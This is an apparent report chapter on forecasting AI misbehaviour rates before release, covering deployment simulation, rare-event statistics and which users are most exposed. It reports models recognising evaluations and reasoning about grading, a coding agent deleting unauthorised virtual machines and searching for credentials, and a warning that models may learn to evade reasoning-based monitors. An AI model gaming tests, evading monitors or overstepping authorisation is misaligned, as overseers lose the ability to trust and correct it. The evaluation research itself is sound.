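A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in actual use, and a forecast based on its test replies would then underestimate how often it misbehaves. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete conversations as real use or tests. It classed 5.4 per cent of the real conversations and 5.1 per cent of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100 per cent for traditional tests, including public coding and mathematics benchmarks. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called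 solution.py were easy clues. The real conversations it misclassified were mostly from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

That experiment measures what a model can detect when asked. The researchers also looked for *metagaming*, unprompted reasoning about how the model's work will be graded or monitored. It appeared in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and 0.08 per cent of simulated ones, but in 62 to 76 per cent of tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating.

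In these comparisons, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice that it didn't write them. The later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6 per cent of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. That traffic came from a mixture of models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. Even so, the low figure for GPT-5.2 may not hold for newer models.

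### Simulating an agent's tools

A chat reply is fairly easy to regenerate, but a coding agent's task is harder to replay because the agent may read files, run commands and call other services hundreds of times, and each result depends on systems that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the tools.

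They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The model playing the tools had four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, including what the tools had returned
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of responses that tools had given in other conversations
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

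An AI judge then saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra help and 49.5 per cent of the time with all four kinds, about what guessing would give.

A result near 50 per cent shows only that this judge, which was based on GPT-5.4, could not tell the difference. In later simulations of Sol and Astra, OpenAI used Sol as the judge, and it picked the simulated version about 42 per cent of the time for both. The original conversation also helps less when the new model approaches the task differently, which is when its behaviour is hardest to predict.

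### Public conversations as a substitute for private ones

Only OpenAI can replay its own traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. The team had each of three GPT-5-series models regenerate the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

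Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50 per cent. This is surprisingly good given that the WildChat conversations were two or three years old.

Forecasts based on WildChat are much less accurate for work that involves tools. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents than in the others. Few people in 2023 were asking ChatGPT to do long tasks, such as spending an hour repairing software. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting.

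Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which graders use to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding the reasoning from graders raised the average WildChat error for misalignment categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled in one category, concealed uncertainty.

Public data may be most useful for comparing companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit, and the two methods ranked them almost identically, although Petri uses invented conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour and WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect common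 faults such as overconfidence. They also warn that GPT-5.4, as an OpenAI model, might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, also from OpenAI, gave almost the same order.

Outsiders also cannot tell how well WildChat predicts actual rates of misbehaviour in other companies' models until those companies check the forecasts against their own private data. The 2.44-fold error is known only because OpenAI made this check, and WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's own models.

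### What the forecasts leave out

The 1.3 million conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. This leaves out people who turned off data sharing, perhaps because they had something to hide. Williams and colleagues also excluded business accounts, temporary chats, and requests from other companies' software. They excluded conversations with attached files because their software could not process them. The forecasts therefore average over only part of the traffic from one access route.

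The simulation also regenerates only a single reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. That may well be true of hate or invented facts, which a grader can usually find in one message, but it is less convincing for emotional dependence, which can build up over weeks. Because the simulation starts from the old model's conversation, it will miss cases where the new model would have steered the conversation differently earlier on.

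Mistakes by the graders are easy to overlook because they affect the forecast and the outcome equally. If a grader misses half of all cases, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 may match the measured rate while the true rate is 20. False alarms distort the measured rate more when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose the true rate is 5 per 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. It will then flag about 15 replies per 100,000, two thirds of them wrongly. A good match shows that the developer can predict what its graders will report, but someone still has to check the graders against human judgement.

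A simulation of this size also cannot measure misbehaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, which needs other methods.

### Use in later system cards

OpenAI used parts of the method before publishing the full account. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated rates of disallowed content on a sample resembling real traffic, as it had for GPT-5.4. It also replayed internal coding tasks and found more misaligned actions than with GPT-5.4. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi thought the new model's greater readiness to act might explain the rise, but still counted the increase as backsliding.

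The fifth step should then have been to check the forecasts for GPT-5.5 against the later rates. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it could not do this fairly because it had changed the simulation so much that the two were not fully comparable. It promised to make such checks possible in future. The changes may well have been improvements, but a developer that revises its method with every release can avoid finding out whether its last forecast was right. Keeping the old version of the simulation running until the check is complete would solve this.

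For GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, OpenAI compared simulations of the new and old models so that errors common to both would largely cancel. OpenAI predicted about 30 per cent fewer false claims of finished work and 10 per cent less concealed uncertainty. It tested for changes at the 10 per cent significance level without correcting for the number of categories tested, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

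The simulation of internal coding work predicted that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' use of Sol. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. The agreement between simulation and monitoring is some of the best evidence for the method, because the simulation involved agentic work and correctly predicted that behaviour would get worse.

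The card for OpenAI's August 2026 update of Sol for ChatGPT, *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no section on Deployment Simulation, but it does show why average rates are useful. In long, deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7 per cent with the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1 per cent with the updated Sol. When OpenAI tried the updated model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. The difficult test may have found a weakness that ordinary conversations rarely expose, or the trial may have been too small to detect it. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

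To assess Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's, a gap too large to be due to chance. But it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. Astra still had 57 per cent fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation, so openly expressed test awareness does not explain the improvement.

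The fall in serious flags might be partly due to a change in what the monitor can detect. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Deleting someone's data is usually visible from the action itself, so the fall is probably at least partly real. But METR (2026), an independent organisation that had evaluated Sol in June, warned that a sharp fall in bad behaviour in later models could mean that they had learned to evade detection. METR added that nobody can rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a collection of public conversations does not provide.

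## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical assistant runs it on 1 million typical messages before release and finds no serious failure. After release the assistant will receive 1 billion messages a week, so a failure too rare to appear in the test could still happen every day. Testing billions of messages would cost too much, but the developer can calculate how common an unseen failure might be. Researchers have also developed several ways to estimate how often rare failures occur from much smaller tests.

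### What a clean sample proves

If each message has a probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others, the chance that n messages all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants to know how large p could be before a clean sample became surprising. By convention, surprising means a chance of 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n. This result is called the *rule of three*. After n trials without a failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n.

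If 1 million test messages produce no failures, the upper limit is 3 failures per million messages, or 3,000 a week for the assistant. The true weekly number may well be zero, but the test result is also compatible with thousands.

A sample of one million messages has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10 million messages, because 0.9999999 to the power of one million is 0.905. After release, the same fault would occur about 100 times in a week of a billion messages. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that Deployment Simulation has this limit.

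The developer would need 30 million messages without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 10 million. Estimating the rate takes far more. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that it takes about 10 million samples to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth of that size. Estimating a rate of one in 10 million with the same relative precision would take a billion samples, or a week of the assistant's traffic.

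As with any measured rate, the true limit is higher if the grader misses some failures.

### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

A test that records only pass or fail for each query discards useful information. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can get different replies. Two queries may both pass even though one would fail once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion.

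Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. From these probabilities, p₁ to pₙ, they calculate two kinds of risk for n queries:

Worst-query risk = the largest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

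*Worst-query risk* is the chance that the most dangerous query causes a failure on one try. *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once. If 10,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the worst-query risk is only 0.01 per cent but the aggregate risk is 63 per cent. If one query has a 63 per cent chance and the other 9,999 have none, the aggregate risk is the same, but anyone who knows that query will probably cause a failure on the first try. Blocking a single query would eliminate the risk only in the second case.

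To forecast the worst query among many, Jones and colleagues look at how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the sample grows. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that each further tenfold increase will shrink it by another third. The worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

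The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They plot the logarithm of the share of queries that reach each score, fit a straight line, and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The maxima of large samples tend towards one of three families of distributions, and for one of these, the Gumbel family, the tail is straight on this scale. The researchers assume that the scores belong to this family, and they support the assumption with an analogy to other regularities in language models and with the quality of the fit.

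A few data points can change the forecast a lot. If the one-in-100 query in the example had a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, the exponent would shrink by only a fifth with each tenfold increase in queries, and the forecast for 100,000 queries would be one in 360 instead of one in 60.

### How accurate the extrapolations were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the actual results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also tried a simpler forecast, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries in the smaller sample instead of fitting a line to the ten worst.

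The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level.

| Quantity forecast | Straight-line fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

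The log-normal fit does badly because ordinary queries, which make up most of the sample, determine its shape. It estimates the extremes somewhat too low, and as a result vastly underestimates how many queries exceed a high threshold.

When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes, the share was 72 per cent. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the 28 per cent that missed must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average, and a developer can't tell in advance whether its own forecast is one of them.

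The direction of the errors is more reassuring. The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal fit. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the straight-line method tends to overestimate the risk, as a screening method should.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any replies. A model could give the same information in many other sentences, so that probability understates the real risk. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated hundreds of replies per query and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in them. The average error in estimating worst-query risk was only 0.17 powers of ten. Keywords are a crude measure of useful help, but the result suggests the method can work on whole replies.

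The models were Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all released in 2024, and versions of the first two from before safety training. Anthropic has replaced them several times since, so their failure rates are of historical interest. The evidence about the method is still relevant, but it covers forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had tested. Forecasting the assistant's billion queries a week from 1,000 test queries would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect this to need only slightly more extrapolation on their graph, which is optimistic because nobody has the data to check whether the line stays straight that far out. Refitting the line during deployment, as they suggest, is safer because each week of use would shorten the remaining extrapolation.

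### Asking the same question many times

Measuring elicitation probabilities directly can take a very large number of samples. A model that gives a harmful reply to a query once in 10,000 tries will usually give none in a hundred, so it will look safe.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small, safety-trained open models. They first generated one reply to each request by taking the model's most likely next word at every step. They then drew 10,000 random replies to each request, and an automated judge assessed them. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

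| Model | One most-likely reply | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe in the single-reply test. With more replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests, but the order reversed after about 1,000 replies per request. A ranking based on a few replies may therefore be wrong for a product with millions of users.

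Some of the increase may come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63 per cent of requests even if the model never misbehaved. But with Olmo-3-7B, the judge used here flagged replies to only 17.9 per cent of requests. Unless the judge raises many more false alarms with some models than with others, they can't explain most of the Llama and Qwen results.

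### Importance sampling

The last column of that table took more than 3 million replies per model. *Importance sampling* reduces the number by drawing replies from a second model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues made this second model by altering the first one so that it became less safe but otherwise stayed as similar as possible. They estimate the original model's probability of a harmful reply like this:

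Estimate = (1 ÷ k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of replies drawn and xᵢ is one of them. The judge sets h(xᵢ) to 1 if that reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model gives that reply with probability p(xᵢ), and the altered model with probability q(xᵢ). The ratio p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ) is the reply's *weight*, which is small when the altered model gives the reply much more often than the original.

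Suppose a query has only two possible harmful replies, A and B, and the original model gives one or the other once in 10,000 tries. The table compares two altered models.

| Harmful reply | Original model | Good altered model | Weight | Poor altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| B | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 8 |

Among 500 replies from the good altered model, about 250 are harmful. Each harmful reply has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500, or 0.0001, which is correct. With 500 replies from the original model, the developer would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful reply.

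The poor altered model also misbehaves half the time, but almost always by giving reply A. In 99.5 per cent of tests with 500 replies, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In the remaining tests, B appears and its weight of 8 makes the estimate about 160 times the true value. The average over many tests is correct, but a developer runs only one or a few. Repeating the test would probably give the same low figure and make it look reliable.

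In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage and warn that the weights in a finite sample cannot rule it out, because the replies that would reveal it are missing from the sample. Parulekar and Liu (2026) also report, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, that existing methods can return estimates that are zero or systematically wrong for the rarest events. A very low estimate from importance sampling is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high estimate is of danger.

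Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. However, their check on the estimates is weak for the rarest failures. They compared the estimates with plain samples of 10,000 replies, in which a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing. They left out queries with no observed failure, so the remaining reference figures for rare failures were probably too high.

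Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing events whose true probabilities they could establish separately, such as whether particular words appear in the output. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for the training of the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate, 95 per cent of estimates for events in this range were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The tests used two small models and mostly harmless events, so they are good evidence for the mathematics but much weaker evidence that the method would work on a deceptive agent. The method does have a practical advantage over Angell and colleagues', because it can start without examples of the failure.

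*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, so it needs no second one. The method repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished replies that seem to be heading for the failure. All of these methods for making failures more common in the sample need access to a model's internal workings, or at least to the probabilities it assigns to words. Developers have this access for their own models, but outside assessors of closed models usually don't.

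### Small changes in wording

An accurate estimate for one query may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or trying to get past safeguards. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten.

To check that these changes were real, they took the rewrite with the highest estimated risk for each of 100 requests and drew 100 fresh replies. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11 to 61 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17 to 64 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 5 to 31 per cent for Phi-4. An ordinary user who rephrases a question after a refusal does much the same thing as this test, which involved no attack on the models.

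A developer therefore needs estimates for a whole population of wordings. If F is the share of tested queries whose risk is at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. Angell and colleagues used 30 per cent of their 7,725 rewrites to forecast the worst-query risk among the other 70 per cent, and the forecasts were accurate. But the split was random, so almost every original request had rewrites in both parts. The result shows that the method can predict the worst-query risk for new wordings of familiar requests, but the experiment did not test the harder task of predicting it for new requests.

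Failures can also cluster in a few inputs for no obvious reason. Kim and colleagues gave three models about 100,000 versions of each of several school arithmetic problems, changing only the names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. By learning which values led to errors and sampling them more often, they measured failure rates with up to 156 times fewer runs. They reported only problems on which a model failed often enough to study, so the largest reductions may not carry over to a model that hardly ever fails.

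### Sampling risky messages more heavily

A developer with records of real use can take advantage of such clusters without altering any model. In *stratified sampling*, the developer divides messages into groups, tests more of the groups where failures seem likely, and weights each group's result by its share of real traffic:

Overall rate = Σ (share of traffic in the group × failure rate in the group's sample)

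*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, drew half its sample from each of two marketplaces, although one held 64.4 per cent of the add-ons and the other 35.6 per cent. It therefore weighted each add-on from the larger marketplace by 0.644 ÷ 0.5, or 1.29, and each from the smaller one by 0.71.

Suppose a filter marks 1 per cent of the hypothetical assistant's messages as sensitive, and 90 of the 100 weekly failures occur among those 10 million messages. If the developer tests 500,000 sensitive messages and 500,000 others, it can expect 4.5 failures among the sensitive ones, and the chance of finding none falls from 90 per cent to about 1 per cent. Each of those failures represents 20 in a week of real traffic.

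But the upper limit on all failures rises. If the 500,000 sampled ordinary messages contain no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 failures per million, or 5,940 among the 990 million ordinary messages the assistant receives each week. The limit from the simple random sample of a million was 3,000. Stratified sampling gives a much better estimate of the failures the developer expects, but a weaker check on those it doesn't. It improves the overall limit only if the developer has separate evidence that the filter rarely misses a dangerous message.

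Pinterest has used a version of this method every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates what share of views go to posts that break its rules. Posts with many views and high risk scores are more likely to enter the sample, so the calculation divides each sampled post's contribution by its chance of selection. Every viewed post has some chance of selection, even if it has no risk score yet, so poor risk scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

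The team also reports an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the assistant, with weights of 20 and 1,980, it comes to about 510,000 out of the million messages tested.

Large weights magnify a grader's mistakes as well. If the assistant's grader wrongly flags one harmless message in a million, there is a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm among the 500,000 ordinary messages, and each would add 1,980 failures a week to the estimate. Dobi and colleagues correct for errors with the formula

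True rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

where f is the share of harmless items that the grader flags and r is the share of violations that it catches. This works when violations are fairly common. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million messages, the developer would have to know f to within a tiny fraction of one in a million. It is easier to have people check the handful of flagged messages.

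### When later inputs differ from the tested ones

All these methods assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive after release. If the distributions differ, extra samples make the estimate more precise for the test distribution but do not correct for the difference.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of extreme replies. It needs only prompts and replies, so it works on closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method turns random numbers into prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, and generates variations whose replies are at least as extreme. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach events with a probability of about one in 1,000. The researchers used this to study replies that run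 on far too long, and the estimated probabilities depended heavily on how they generated the prompts. They ask readers to treat the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The results can be used to compare models on identical prompts, but multiplying them by a billion messages would not show how many such replies to expect after release.

An adaptive adversary, who uses each reply to revise the next request, deliberately violates the assumption. Suppose that one wording in 10,000 gets forbidden help 10 per cent of the time and the others never do. The average success rate is then one in 100,000, and someone who makes 20 attempts with randomly chosen wordings has a 0.02 per cent chance of at least one success. An adversary who finds the wording that works and repeats it 20 times has an 88 per cent chance. If that person posts it online and 10,000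 people try it once each, about 1,000 will succeed, compared with the 0.1 expected from the average rate.

The developer's estimate was correct for the queries it sampled, but the adversary then changed which queries people sent. Worst-query risk is a better guide because it would show the 10 per cent. Even that figure is a minimum, since an adversary can write a query unlike any in the sample. Jones and colleagues tested only adversaries who do not adapt, and left the effect of changing inputs to later work.

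Testers can also search for wordings that cause failures, as an adversary would. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare to come up in practice, and may miss others because it covered the wrong wordings.

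## Finding the people most exposed

Adversaries seek out dangerous replies, but some ordinary users also receive far more of them than the average suggests. Suppose the hypothetical assistant, with 10 million weekly users and 1 billion messages a week, gives 10 harmful replies per million messages, or 10,000 a week, for example by agreeing with a user's delusion. If each goes to a different user picked at random, 1 user in 1,000 receives one each week. If each goes to a different person within the same 1 per cent of users, 1 in 10 of those 100,000 people receives one each week.

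The gap widens over a year, although the misbehaviour rate is the same in both cases. In the first case, about 5 per cent of users receive at least one harmful reply, and very few receive a second. In the second, 99 per cent of users receive none, and the rest receive about five each.

### More exposure and greater susceptibility

A user's expected harm depends on how many messages they send, how often the replies are harmful, and how much damage a harmful reply does to that person. The first two determine exposure, and the third is susceptibility.

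Heavy use alone can't explain the 1 in 10. Suppose the number of weekly messages per user is lognormal, with a mean of 100 and a log standard deviation of 1.5. The median user then sends 32 messages a week, while the top 1 per cent send at least 1,060 each and together send a fifth of all messages. If every message carried the same risk, this group would receive a fifth of the harmful replies, which is one a week for every 50 people in it. To reach 1 in 10, their messages would also have to be about five times as risky as the average, perhaps because of what they discuss or how long their conversations run.

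A person can use a system rarely and still be highly susceptible to harm. Someone who sends three messages a week may be seriously harmed by a single reply that supports a growing delusion, while a healthy heavy user might laugh at the same reply. A limit on long sessions would reduce the heavy user's exposure but wouldn't help the light user, who needs better replies. A developer can count messages in its logs, but it can only guess at a user's health from what the user writes.

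Chemical regulators also struggle to protect susceptible people with a single number. In *Probabilistic risk assessment approaches better protect susceptible populations*, Coyle, Barnhart and colleagues (2025) argue that cautious single values are stricter than the general population needs, yet don't make clear how well susceptible groups are protected. They recommend using distributions instead. For AI, Parikh and colleagues name adolescents, people in mental health crises and patients with low health literacy as groups at higher risk. An assessor could start with those groups and divide each by how often, how long and why people use the system, and how much they depend on it.

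### Users who show signs of distress

The small percentages that OpenAI published in October 2025 represent many people. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. Multiplying the percentages by that number gives the headcounts below.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
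|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (wider definition) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs and so appear in more than one row, which means adding the rows would overstate the total. The rows also don't measure how well ChatGPT answered. Even specialists find that hard to judge. Clinicians who rated replies in these areas for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

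Messages suggesting emotional attachment cluster even more than those suggesting psychosis or mania. At these rates, each affected person would send the hypothetical assistant about 20 messages a week suggesting emotional attachment, compared with 14 for psychosis or mania.

The yearly share also cannot be calculated from the weekly share alone. If 0.15 per cent of users show signs of attachment each week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15 per cent, if they are always the same people, to nearly 8 per cent, if they are different people every week. The first pattern would call for lasting support for a small group, while the second would suggest short episodes in a much larger one. A developer can tell the two patterns apart only by following users over time.

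### Differences between topics

The risk can depend heavily on what someone uses an AI system for. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

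Potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe form, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases and all three forms, the rate was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, 5 per cent for health and wellness, and below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. The overall average is therefore a poor estimate of exposure for someone who uses Claude mainly to talk about a failing marriage.

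About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Disempowerment potential generally rose with both vulnerability and dependence on the AI, so the people least able to resist a bad influence were more likely to be exposed to one.

Conversations with the potential for harm do not always lead to it. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

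Sharma and colleagues calculated rates per conversation and examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether 50 severe conversations came from 50 people or from one. Their result is good evidence about which topics are riskier, but it can't be used to calculate the share of users who had severe conversations.

User ratings would be a poor way to find these cases. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential had higher approval than average. Approval was lower where people had acted on the advice in ways they seemed to regret, but still above average where they had adopted false beliefs. A developer that relied on complaints would be least likely to hear about the false beliefs.

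### Heavy users and loneliness

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed individual users who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. They used automated classifiers to check these people's conversations for signs such as loneliness or affection towards the chatbot.

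Among about 6,000 mainly English-speaking heavy users, most triggered a typical classifier for emotional use in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few of them did so in more than half of their conversations. Heavy use was therefore only a rough guide to emotional use, even at the extreme. Most users' rates stayed flat or fell over time, but a small group's rose.

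The same teams also ran a trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

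On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised less with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain either change. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT socialised less, depended more on the chatbot, and were lonelier at the end than those who spent less, after adjusting for how lonely they had been at the start. Phang and colleagues divided the participants into tenths by total time, and the groups that used it most showed significant falls in socialising and rises in dependence.

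The heaviest user in the trial spent only 28 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and the average participant spent 5.3. Someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours every night is far outside that range. Each tenth of the participants contained only about 98 people, and 61 per cent of recruits had dropped out. If people who felt worse were more likely to leave, the trial would have missed some of the people it was most important to observe.

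The trial also shows that an assessor can misjudge who is dependent by looking at what people use a system for. Fang and colleagues found that, among heavy users, those who discussed impersonal topics were more dependent than those who chose their own topics. A search limited to emotional conversations would miss people who can no longer make an ordinary decision without asking the AI.

### Whether heavy use causes the harm

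The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and topic, but participants chose how much time to spend, so the link between time and loneliness is a correlation. Chatbots may make people lonelier, people who are becoming lonelier may turn to chatbots, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both.

Selection alone can make distress more common among heavy users than light ones. Suppose 2 per cent of the hypothetical assistant's users are in distress for reasons unrelated to the assistant, and a quarter of them become heavy users, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. Distress is then almost six times as common among heavy users (9.3 per cent) as among light ones (1.6 per cent).

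That result would mean the assistant had not caused the distress, but it would still matter for the assessment. If heavy users send 1,000 messages a week and other users send 50, the 2 per cent of users who are in distress send 5.7 per cent of messages. An assessor who assumed that exposure and susceptibility were independent would underestimate the number of replies that reach people in distress by almost two thirds.

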